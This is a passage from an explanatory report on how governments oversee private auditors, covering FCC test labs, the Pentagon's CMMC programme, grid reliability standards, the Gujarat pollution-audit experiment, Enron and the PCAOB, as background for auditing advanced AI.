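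The Commission's decisions could give auditors the benchmarks they lack, but only if auditors can read them. The Commission didn't publish its reasoning on X; a committee of the US House of Representatives released it in January 2026. When Alaphilippe's organisation, EU DisinfoLab, asked the Commission why it hadn't published the reasoning, it replied in part that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. In May 2026 the European Ombudsman found maladministration because the Commission hadn't individually examined X's risk assessment report before refusing to disclose it, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that the Commission has begun a general evaluation of the DSA, which it aims to finish by November 2027.

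## Private certifiers for radio equipment, defence contractors and the power grid

The European Commission builds its own cases against platforms, but some American agencies leave most auditing to private bodies and retain some control. They can approve the standard, accredit the auditor, repeat a sample of the checks, or reserve the most sensitive cases for government staff. The systems for radio equipment, defence contractors' computer networks and the electricity grid combine these controls differently.

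### Radio equipment and the "bad labs" rule

A badly designed phone or wifi router can interfere with other people's radio signals, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits what such devices may emit. It also limits how much radio energy a user's body may absorb. Before a manufacturer can sell a new phone in the United States, an accredited laboratory measures its signals and writes a report, and a private certification body reviews the report and decides whether to approve the phone. The manufacturer chooses and pays both the laboratory and the certification body, as a European device maker does with its notified body. According to Stein and colleagues, private auditors collect and judge the evidence in this arrangement, while public bodies judge only the auditors.

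The FCC still plays a small part in individual approvals. According to its *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), the FCC can list types of equipment or testing for which certifiers must ask the agency for guidance before granting approval. Certifiers must also send the FCC the test data behind every approval, and the public can read whatever isn't confidential.

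The FCC recognises 39 certifiers, 23 in the United States and 16 in seven countries that have mutual recognition agreements with it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, accredits the American ones. Accreditation bodies must reassess each laboratory at least every two years. The FCC can withdraw recognition if a certifier loses its accreditation, or for "just cause".

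Certifiers must also retest samples of the product types they have approved, which can expose a manufacturer that changed its design after approval. Retesting is a weaker check on the certifiers themselves, because they have little reason to look hard for their own mistakes. The FCC can also ask manufacturers for samples and test them in its own laboratory.

In May 2025 the FCC adopted a rule against what it calls "bad labs". According to Cooley's *FCC Acts in Campaign Against ‘Bad’ Equipment Test Labs* (2025), the rule bars laboratories, certifiers and laboratory accreditors owned, controlled or directed by "prohibited entities", which include foreign adversaries. That September the FCC (2025) began proceedings against seven laboratories that it said the Chinese government owned or controlled. Four others had already let their recognition expire. In February 2026 the FCC withdrew recognition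 from four laboratories in mainland China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Withdraws Four Product Test Lab Approvals Citing Control by ‘Foreign Adversary’* (2026). By the end of April the FCC (2026) had withdrawn or refused recognition for 23 laboratories.

The accreditors hadn't necessarily made a mistake, since they assess whether a laboratory can measure accurately and, as the FCC notes, don't consider national security. One of the laboratories in the proceedings, CTTL, belongs to a Chinese research institute, and an FCC document shows that the agency had last recognised it in July 2024. The new rule lets the FCC remove a laboratory because of who controls it, without showing that it falsified a test. That is reasonable if the concern is espionage or a hidden weakness in a router, since a laboratory could report the radio signals correctly and still give a design to a hostile government.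 But the number of laboratories removed doesn't indicate how many unsafe devices they had passed.

On 30 April 2026, the FCC created a faster review for equipment on its guidance list that is tested by a laboratory in the United States or in a country with a reciprocal agreement. It also required laboratories and certifiers to disclose where their employees work, and set up a confidential channel for reporting violations. It proposed to stop recognising laboratories and certifiers in countries without reciprocal agreements, whoever owns them. That would give the FCC more legal leverage over those it still recognised, but manufacturers that build and test their products in China would have to get them tested in another country.

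### Defence contractors and the limits of self-attestation

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, buys from about 200,000 companies. Many of them hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings of weapon parts. Since 2016 the department has required contractors with such information to meet 110 security requirements from NIST, but it mostly relied on the contractors' own statements that they complied. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors did not apply the requirements consistently, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The department responded in 2020 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it simplified from five levels to three in 2021.

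The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits CMMC's private assessors, explains that self-assessments tend to be too generous because companies usually give the job to their own computer staff, who would have to report their own shortcomings to their bosses. The Cyber AB had to meet the 110 requirements itself, and it admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice audit and government assessment that followed. It is hardly neutral, since its existence depends on outside assessment, but the admission is still telling because the organisation specialises in these requirements.

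CMMC matches the auditor to the sensitivity of the information.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Assessor under the full programme | Allowed in contracts since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year | Self-assessment |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company or, for most contractors, an accredited private firm, every three years | Self-assessment only |
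| 3 | The most critical controlled information | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors, after a private Level 2 assessment | No Level 3 requirement |

A contractor chooses and hires a private assessor, which uploads the results to a government system. Government assessors also check the private assessors' networks. At every level, the contractor must affirm each year that it still complies. It can hold a provisional Level 2 status with some gaps, but must close them within 180 days.

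The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and required self-assessments. The second, due on 10 November 2026, would have made private assessments compulsory for many contracts, with Level 3 following in 2027 and the full programme in 2028. By August 2026, The Cyber AB counted more than 110 assessment firms, over 1,100 certified assessors and about 2,000 contractors with Level 2 certificates. Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* (2026), a vendor's blog post from earlier in the year, puts the number of companies that need one at 76,598, matching the department's 2024 estimate. On these figures, fewer than 3% had a certificate.

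It is less clear whether a shortage of assessors was to blame. *CMMC Bottleneck*, by ISI, a company that sells compliance services, puts the assessors' capacity at 1,496 assessments a month, of which contractors were using 8%. If so, the immediate problem was that contractors weren't ready. But assessing 76,598 companies every three years would take about 2,130 assessments a month, so capacity would have to grow by more than 40%. GAO found that the department had not assessed and documented how it would handle a shortage of private assessors. Officials pointed to waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme.

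The costs can be large for a small company. The head of a five-person company told Congress that the company had received a quote of just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per employee, to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any faults, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) gives a Small Business Administration estimate of up to about $593,800 for a small firm.

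Much of this money would pay for security rather than the audit. The Cyber AB's own list of the main costs includes an outside technology provider and special software licences, and contractors had to meet the 110 requirements long before CMMC. If the outside audit were dropped, a company that had already met them would mainly save the cost of the assessor and the paperwork. A company that would save several hundred thousand dollars probably hadn't met them, which is the problem CMMC was meant to expose.

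### The suspension of the second phase

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the second phase. It claimed that the programme was "forcing innovative companies out" of the defence industry, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026). During the suspension, contracts may not require private Level 2 assessments or government Level 3 assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). The security requirements still apply. The Department of War's *About CMMC* says the department will enforce them through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments".

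SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department asked contractors for comments and received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause. Their support is unsurprising, because these companies would have to pay. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also objected that CMMC relies too much on assessments at a single point in time. Her objection is reasonable, because a company can pass in March and install an insecure server in April. But self-assessment every three years has the same weakness, and nobody outside the company checks the result.

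A task force proposed short- and medium-term steps in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). A witness at the November hearing said the task force saw clearer marking of sensitive information as the best way to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. Contractors complain that agencies mark information inconsistently, so a supplier may have to secure a whole package of drawings when only a few need protection. Better marking would cut costs without weakening the check on the companies still subject to it. The second phase was still on hold at the time of the hearing.

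Some large contractors may keep demanding certificates from their suppliers anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* summarises a Redspin survey in which only 23.3% of prime contractors, who deal directly with the government, were relaxing the requirement and another 39.5% were undecided. Redspin sells certification assessments, and companies that care about certification may have been more likely to reply.

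The government can also sue a contractor that misstates its security. In November 2026 ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that, among other things, they had submitted inaccurate assessments, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The alleged false claims for payment began in January 2018, nearly nine years earlier. Such cases may make executives more careful about what they sign, but they come too late to protect the information in the meantime.

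### Reliability standards for the power grid

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, where power lines belonging to FirstEnergy, the operator of Davis-Besse, touched overgrown trees. The industry's reliability standards were voluntary. Congress made them enforceable in 2005 and divided the work between the industry and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

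The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, manages the drafting. Its standards for the bulk power system (large power plants and high-voltage lines) cover matters from tree trimming to cybersecurity. A team of mostly industry specialists writes a draft and publishes it for comment. Utilities, generators, large customers and other groups then vote, and a standard normally needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass. If NERC's board adopts the standard, it goes to FERC.

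FERC can approve the standard or send it back. It can also order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but it can't write or amend one itself. If the voters reject a standard that FERC ordered, NERC's board can use a special procedure to break the deadlock. It did so in 2024, after voters rejected a standard on how wind, solar and battery plants must respond to disturbances on the grid.

Six regional bodies audit the companies under powers that NERC delegates to them. Their auditors choose which requirements to examine based partly on the risk a company poses, then review its records and interview its staff. Companies also report their own violations. A utility's location normally determines which regional body audits it, so it can't choose its auditor. The regional body proposes any penalty, which NERC and FERC can review. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty against a group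 of unnamed companies for 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards.

The time it takes to develop a standard varies widely. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, and FERC later ordered a standard on physical security. In December 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in software from SolarWinds, whose customers included utilities. Partly in response, FERC ordered a standard on monitoring for intruders already inside a network.

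| Step | Physical security | Monitoring inside networks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, or its discovery | April 2013 | December 2020 |
| FERC orders a standard | March 2014 | January 2023 |
| NERC submits it | May 2014 | June 2024 |
| FERC approves it | November 2014 | June 2025 |
| First main deadline for companies | October 2015 | October 2028 |

The physical security standard took two and a half years from attack to deadline. The monitoring standard will take nearly eight, and some sites have until 2030 to comply. The industry's vote explains only part of the delay. FERC took two years to issue its order and another year to review the resulting standard, and companies then got more than three years to buy and install equipment. The physical security standard was easier to write quickly because it covered relatively few critical sites and let their owners choose how to protect them.

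A slow process gives the engineers who run grid equipment time to review a proposed security measure, and they are likely to notice if it could shut that equipment down. But attackers can change their methods in weeks. NERC partly compensates by issuing alerts, which can recommend urgent action and require companies to report what they have done, although the recommended action isn't mandatory. Standards can also stay useful for longer if they require companies to find and fix new weaknesses without listing them in advance. The auditor then has to judge whether the company looked hard enough, a difficulty that auditors of online platforms also face.

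### What each lever can correct

By approving the standard, the state can influence every company at once with relatively few staff. But this power is awkward to use when the regulator can't edit the text. If FERC returned a weak standard, the grid would keep the old one, or have none at all, until the industry produced another. FERC therefore has a reason to approve an imperfect standard and order improvements, as it did with network monitoring in 2025. Even a good standard doesn't help if the auditor is careless.

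Accreditation checks an auditor's competence, and an auditor that loses accreditation may lose its whole business. That threat is most credible when other auditors can take over the work. The FCC has 39 certifiers and can probably do without a few. The Defense Department would have more trouble expelling a large assessment firm if tens of thousands of contractors were waiting for certificates. The FCC's experience with Chinese laboratories also shows that the state has to decide in advance what would disqualify an auditor, since a test of competence won't detect a conflict of loyalty.

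Repeating a sample of checks is the most direct way to find out whether an auditor's judgements are right, but a small sample can easily miss errors. Suppose a certifier wrongly approves 2% of products. If the regulator retests 50 at random, it has a 36% chance of finding no errors. Retesting 200 lowers that chance to about 2%, but doing so for each of the FCC's 39 certifiers would take 7,800 tests. The regulator could test fewer products by choosing suspicious ones, but it could not then use the results to estimate how often the certifier is wrong.

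When the government assesses the most sensitive cases itself, its scarce experts work where a mistake would do the most harm. This works only if the government can identify those cases, and the complaints about marking suggest that the Defense Department often has trouble sorting its own information. An attacker might also learn a good deal about a weapon by combining less sensitive files from several suppliers that would not get a government assessment.

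This lever also keeps government assessors in practice. An agency that only reads other people's reports may eventually lose the ability to tell good ones from bad. CMMC's government assessors were to examine the Level 3 contractors as well as the private assessment firms, so they would have known from their own work what a competent assessment looks like. They can still assess selected contractors during the suspension, but contracts can't require the Level 3 assessments that the programme reserved for them.

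## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

European device makers, online platforms and American defence contractors all choose and pay the firms that audit them. Defenders argue that auditors have to protect their reputations, because nobody trusts a report from a firm known to be lenient. But the client may only want a report that satisfies the regulator, and a lenient auditor can supply one cheaply.

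### What a client is worth

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $100,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five more years. The firm then finds a serious fault. If it reports the fault, the client will leave and the firm will lose $500,000. If it stays quiet, there is a 5% chance that someone will find out, and the fines, lawsuits and lost business would then cost $4 million. The expected cost of staying quiet is 0.05 × $4 million, or $200,000, which is less than the cost of reporting. Reporting is cheaper only when the chance of exposure exceeds 12.5%.

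If the firm also makes $300,000 a year from consulting for the same client, staying silent protects $2 million, and honesty is the better choice only if the chance of exposure exceeds 50%. But if a regulator assigns and pays the auditor, the auditor has no business from the client to lose. Even a 1% chance of exposure then makes honesty the better choice, unless the client offers a bribe.

Auditors have professional pride, and clients often keep their auditor after a bad report, as most online platforms did. But an auditor that wants to please a client can, for example, take fewer samples or announce its visits to avoid collecting unfavourable evidence. It can also collect that evidence and accept a weak explanation for it, which is harder to punish because judgements differ.

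An auditor can favor a client without intending to. The psychologists Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in 2002 that accountants cannot stay impartial when they are closely involved with a client's interests. If that is right, penalties for lying will miss many bad audits, because the auditors sincerely believe what they sign.

### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly private audit because the state's own pollution inspections were seen as failing. Each plant hired and paid its auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

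Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. This happened despite seemingly strict rules, which limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant and let the board revoke its certification for false reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the board's help and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 in the old one.

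Under the reform, the researchers assigned each plant a random auditor, whom the plant had to accept. They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool, enough to cover the cost of the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

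Late in the second year, the engineers also checked plants in the old system without warning those plants' auditors. The table compares the two groups across all pollutants, using rounded estimates.

| System | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to repeat checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: plant chooses and pays | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
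| Reformed | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The readings for airborne particles suggest that auditors had produced these reports by inventing values that would pass without looking suspiciously low. In the old system, 73% of the auditors' particle readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

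Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more pollution under the reform. The result therefore can't be due to better auditors volunteering for the new system.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little reason to clean up, even if its auditor reported honestly.

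The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change had its own effect, but there was no randomised comparison for it. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have had much effect, since an unsupervised auditor could simply have kept the extra money.

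The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. A wider limitation is that nobody can repeat an online platform's judgement about its risks as neatly as a second team can remeasure the dust from a chimney.

### Garages and factories

Two observational studies suggest that the problem isn't limited to Gujarat. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests by more than 11,000 private garages in New York State, where drivers choose the garage. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Competition normally improves a service for the customer, but here the customer's wish to pass conflicted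 with the public's interest in clean air.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzes nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the brand did. They also reported fewer when an auditor had visited the factory before and when the team had less training. The researchers adjusted for many differences between factories, but those that pay for their own audits may still be better run in ways the data don't record. The Gujarat result is more convincing because the plants that had to give up their auditors were chosen at random.

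### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Outside auditors have checked company accounts for much longer than they have checked factories or online platforms. Enron, a Texas energy company, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen had also taken on much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work.

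In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron because of its aggressive accounting. They kept it as a client. According to a record of the meeting, fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. After Enron complained about him, Andersen took him off its Enron work.

Enron had hidden debts and losses in partnerships, some of them run by its own finance chief. In November 2001 it cut its reported profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and it went bankrupt the next month. In 2002 a jury convicted Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice by shredding documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm's clients had already left.

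The Andersen partners who handled Enron had much more of their careers invested in that client than the firm as a whole did. For the firm, Enron's fees seem too small to have justified the risk, since they were less than 1% of the roughly $9 billion in worldwide revenue that it stood to lose. A firm's reputation protects the public only if the people who sign its audits care about that reputation as much as the firm's owners should.

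Accounting firms were supposed to catch each other's bad auditing through peer review. Weeks after Enron filed for bankruptcy, its auditor, Andersen, announced that it had passed a review by Deloitte.

### An inspector for the auditors

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors must hire them, rather than the managers whose figures are being audited. Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and the lead partner must change every five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget. Some proposals for overseeing AI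 auditors would copy this model.

The PCAOB has more than 500 inspectors, who examine 220 to 230 audit firms a year, according to a PCAOB statement. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others every three years. By law it must publish a report on each inspection.

The best-known result is the rate of "Part I.A" deficiencies. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) defines these as failures so significant that the auditor lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion when it signed. In one case, Deloitte hadn't tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices a company used to record some of its revenue. Such a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong. PCAOB inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public statements, but have no direct access to the company's books.

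Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC audit the companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. The table shows the four firms' combined deficiency rate by inspection year. The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* and the rest from CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026).

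| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

The 2025 rates for the Big Four ranged from 5% at Deloitte and EY to 13% at KPMG, while the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%, according to Flook (2026), *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Inspectors found faults in a much larger share of brokerage audits, 66% of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026), though this count may define a fault differently.

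These rates don't measure the share of all audits that are bad. At Deloitte, inspectors chose 48 of the 64 audits because they looked risky and only 12 at random, and they read only part of each. The PCAOB warns that its results aren't necessarily comparable over time or between firms.

The post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, a Columbia Law School site, doubts that the Big Four improved so much in one year. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5%, and the combined rate fell from 20% to 8%. The post puts the odds that chance alone explains the combined fall at one in 14,000. It also notes that the PCAOB published no explanation, although the board had published a staff study of the previous year's improvement. The four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The author suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings its staff had proposed,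 but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

The firms may well have improved. Their rate had already fallen in 2024, and it had been as low as 12% in 2020. But worse auditing also seems unlikely to explain all of the earlier rise from 12% to 26% in two years. As with findings at nuclear plants, the rate depends partly on how strict the inspectors are.

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB in a budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, worked at EY for 40 years before retiring in 2019, according to the SEC (2026). Nothing public indicates that he influenced EY's result, and an audit regulator needs people who know the work. But his appointment makes it harder to dismiss doubts about a process that outsiders can't see.

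The SEC (2026) cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million. The workforce would also shrink (Bloomberg Government, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%*, 2025). The 2027 budget is $350 million (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). In August 2026 the PCAOB was also preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

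Enforcement slowed sharply after the previous chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed actions over auditing that year before she left and five after. An outgoing chair has reason to finish pending cases before leaving, which may explain some of the gap.

The new leadership also wants to rely more on the audit firms. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), Logothetis has said that inspectors should use each firm's internal assessments to find risky clients and accounts, which could allow them to inspect more audits. But a firm that overlooks a risk would also steer inspectors away from it. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the PCAOB has separately proposed dropping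 a rule that requires the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls.

Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member, thinks the regulator had become too harsh. In Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB Board Member Calls for Sweeping Reforms to Audit Regulator*, she says the PCAOB's enforcement unfairly made auditors look dishonest and discouraged people from joining the profession. Among other changes, she proposes moving its duties to the SEC, which is more directly accountable to Congress.

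The SEC is already hiring investigators for a new group on auditor misconduct. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) reports an SEC official's complaint that audit firms drag out PCAOB cases because the cases stay confidential until they end. That is a reasonable argument for letting the SEC handle them. But the PCAOB hasn't given up enforcement. In November 2026 it reorganised its investigators into five units, including one for the largest international firms (Ceresney, June and Flinn, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*, 2026).

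### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is a judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. From 1975 the SEC formally recognised certain rating agencies, and regulators used their ratings in financial rules, for example to set how much capital a firm had to hold against a bond. The borrower usually chose and paid the agency.

Before 2008, banks that packaged home loans into securities could show a planned deal to several rating agencies before hiring one. An agency that demanded more protection for investors could lose the business. Government recognition of the agencies made this worse in one respect, because many investors needed a high rating to satisfy the rules, whether or not they trusted it.

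Shopping for ratings can mislead investors even if every agency is honest and does its best. If each of three agencies has an independent 20% chance of being too generous, a bank that asks all three and publishes the best rating has a 49% chance of getting one that is too generous (1 − 0.8³).

Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Much of this was due to poor forecasts of house prices, which agencies with no conflict of interest might also have made. But there is evidence that who paid the agency mattered too. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing ratings of the same companies by an agency that the companies paid and one that investors paid. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

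In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their preliminary reviews, so they would be paid something even if the bank hired another agency. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to some securities. The final law only ordered a study of the idea, which the SEC never adopted.

### Public inspectors can be lenient too

A company can't fire a government inspector, but a regulator may still come to serve the industry it oversees. This is called capture, and it can come from job offers, lobbying, friendship or dependence on the industry for information. According to the SEC, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from a PCAOB employee who wanted a job at KPMG. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges that included altering past audit work.

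*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) measured leniency among public inspectors by comparing federal and state bank examiners in the United States. The two take turns inspecting many of the same banks on a schedule fixed by law, using the same rating scale. Federal examiners downgraded these banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Where state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, banks failed more often. The researchers attribute the state examiners' leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to state regulators' smaller resources. They found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks.

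Some inspectors lack the skill to do the job. The SEC received six substantial complaints about the investment manager Bernard Madoff between 1992 and 2008 and conducted three examinations and two investigations. Its inspector general found that the staff were often inexperienced and never verified his supposed trades with an independent party. Madoff was running the largest investment fraud in history, and one such check could have exposed it.

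More inspections don't necessarily help either. In a companion experiment in Gujarat, the same four researchers had the board make extra, randomly chosen visits to some plants. The plants' compliance improved only slightly, apparently because inspectors were better at finding the worst polluters when they used their own judgement. The private audits in the other experiment were introduced because public inspection was weak, and making them honest required outside money and independent engineers.

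### What the remedies can do

Rotation limits how much future business an auditor can protect. In the example at the start, an auditor with one year left would gain only $100,000 by staying silent, and a 2.5% chance of exposure would deter it. But Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, probably because a lenient reputation attracts the next client. The EU generally requires large companies to change audit firms after ten years, with extensions, while the United States requires only the lead partner to change. Changing only the partner keeps more of the firm's knowledge of the client, and the factory study suggests that familiar auditors are more lenient. A new financial auditor has to learn the company's books, so very short terms would be costly.

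Banning auditors from consulting for the companies they audit is worthwhile and relatively easy to enforce, but it addresses only the most obvious part of the conflict of interest. A ban would have given Andersen less to lose by removing about half of its income from Enron. The other $25 million came from the audit itself, and a firm can be reluctant to lose that too.

If a regulator appoints the auditor and pays it from a pool of fees, the client can't reward leniency through either hiring or pay. Both measures are needed. If the plants in Gujarat had still chosen their auditors, they could have looked for lenient ones at the fixed fee. The fee might not have covered the measurements if the regulator had assigned the auditors but let the plants negotiate the price.

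Random assignment also requires enough competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. A multinational bank can realistically use only four firms, some of which may already be selling it consulting. Even fewer organisations can test an advanced AI model. The regulator must also reward good auditors or remove bad ones, because an auditor with guaranteed work has less reason to be thorough.

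A pool can pay for supervision even where companies keep paying their own auditors, as it does for the PCAOB. According to the SEC, a levy on public companies and brokers was to raise $306 million for the PCAOB in 2026. A company that dislikes an inspection cannot withhold its share, but the SEC can cut the total, which leaves the PCAOB exposed to politicians.

Repeat checks directly raise the chance of exposure. In the example, a 20% chance of a reliable check would raise the expected cost of silence to $800,000, above the $500,000 at stake. Repeat checks work best when the second auditor goes back to the original source, as the engineers in Gujarat did. A PCAOB inspector who reads Deloitte's files can see that a test is missing, but may not be able to tell whether the company lied to Deloitte. The checks must also stay independent of the firms they cover, so it matters whether the PCAOB's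 board removed findings in 2026.

Liability makes auditors pay for harm they helped cause, but usually years later, and only if the victims can prove negligence. Women with PIP breast implants spent years in court over what the implants' certifier should have noticed. Governments also can't easily threaten to destroy a large audit firm when so few are left. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters, and prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of taking the firm to trial, where a conviction might have reduced the Big Four to three.

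## What predicts how much of an audit the state does itself

Government inspectors check nuclear plants, and a plant can't replace them with more lenient ones. Governments do far less of the checking for phones or company accounts, where private firms work for the companies they audit. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European, to try to explain this difference. They concluded that public bodies do more of an audit when failures could badly harm outsiders, when safety is uncertain and costly to verify, when the evidence is sensitive, and when a few companies dominate the market. They used this pattern to recommend who should audit advanced AI and to estimate how many people a government would need.

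### Seven factors and their stand-ins

The study covers industries that governments class as critical infrastructure and that innovate quickly, judging by their patents. It examines one typical product or security system from each industry, such as the airworthiness of civil aircraft or the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. To find out who oversees each one, the researchers searched Google and asked ChatGPT, kept the bodies that appeared in both sets of results, and then looked up their roles on official websites and in federal law.

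The researchers scored every regime on seven factors. Most are hard to measure directly, so they used a stand-in for each. For example, they couldn't get data on the average cost of an audit in each industry, so they looked at how invasive the testing is instead. A low rating counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3. The table shows how this works for cybersecurity at nuclear plants.

| Factor | Stand-in | Nuclear cybersecurity | Score |
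|---|---|---|---|
| Potential harm to outsiders | Impact and likelihood of an accident in the UK's National Risk Register | "Catastrophic" impact | 3 |
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of ISO standards, and share still under development | Over 2,000 pages, less than half under development | 2 |
| Cost of verification | Invasiveness of the tests | Inspections and simulations | 2 |
| Sensitivity of information | Official secrecy rules | Restricted | 3 |
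| Market concentration | Herfindahl index | 1,500 | 3 |
| Specialised skills | Typical salary | $122,000 | 2 |
| Public attention | Google News results, 2019–2024 | 43 million | 3 |

The Herfindahl index adds up the squares of all the companies' percentage market shares. Ten companies of equal size would score 10 × 10², or 1,000, and the study rates any score above that as high.

Nuclear cybersecurity has four highs and three mediums, for an average of 2.57. Aviation has three highs and four mediums, for an average of 2.43. Radio equipment has one high, one medium and five lows, for an average of 1.43.

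### The nine regimes in order

The study ranks the regimes by how much of the audit public bodies do. The table follows that ranking and gives the scores for four of the seven factors: harm, sensitivity, skills and public attention, in that order.

| Regime | Four scores | Their average | Steps in which a public body takes part | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
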